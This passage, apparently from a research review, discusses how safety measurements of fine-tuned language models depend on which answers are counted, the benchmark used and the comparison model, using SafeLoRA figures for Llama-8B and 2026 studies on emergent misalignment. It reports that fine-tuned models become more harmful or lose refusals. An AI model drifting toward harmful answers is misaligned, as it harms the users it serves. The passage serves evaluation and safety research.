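Model B appears either much safer or much more dangerous than model A, depending on which answers are counted. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts an answer as misaligned only if it scores below 30 out of 100 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. This excludes most nonsense, but researchers should also report how many answers were coherent.

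Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should first set a target for the model's ability, then compare safety among models that meet it. One of their examples is Llama-8B fine-tuned on school maths, with and without SafeLoRA, a method meant to preserve safety. Ordinary LoRA gave 68.5 per cent accuracy and a 6.9 per cent harmfulness rate. The safest SafeLoRA version cut harmfulness to 2.5 per cent, but its accuracy was only 49.7 per cent. Another SafeLoRA version, which most users would prefer, had 67.8 per cent accuracy and 3.2 per cent harmfulness. Ranking the two SafeLoRA versions by forecast harmfulness alone would put the less capable one first.

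The choice of test can change whether fine-tuning appears to make a model more or less harmful. After training on school maths, Llama-8B was less harmful on one set of harmful requests and more harmful on another. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that changes in misalignment varied widely between categories of behaviour. Models became safer on average about copyright but riskier in many other categories. An internal score could therefore predict one kind of harm well and another badly.

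The comparison model matters too, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares models trained on bad medical advice with the same model trained on correct answers. Every model trains on 6,000 questions and answers, and only the share of harmful answers differs, so the comparison separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning.

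Because behavioural measures are so unstable, Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest developing safety measures based on a model's internal representations. But researchers would still need to measure behaviour well to validate those measures.
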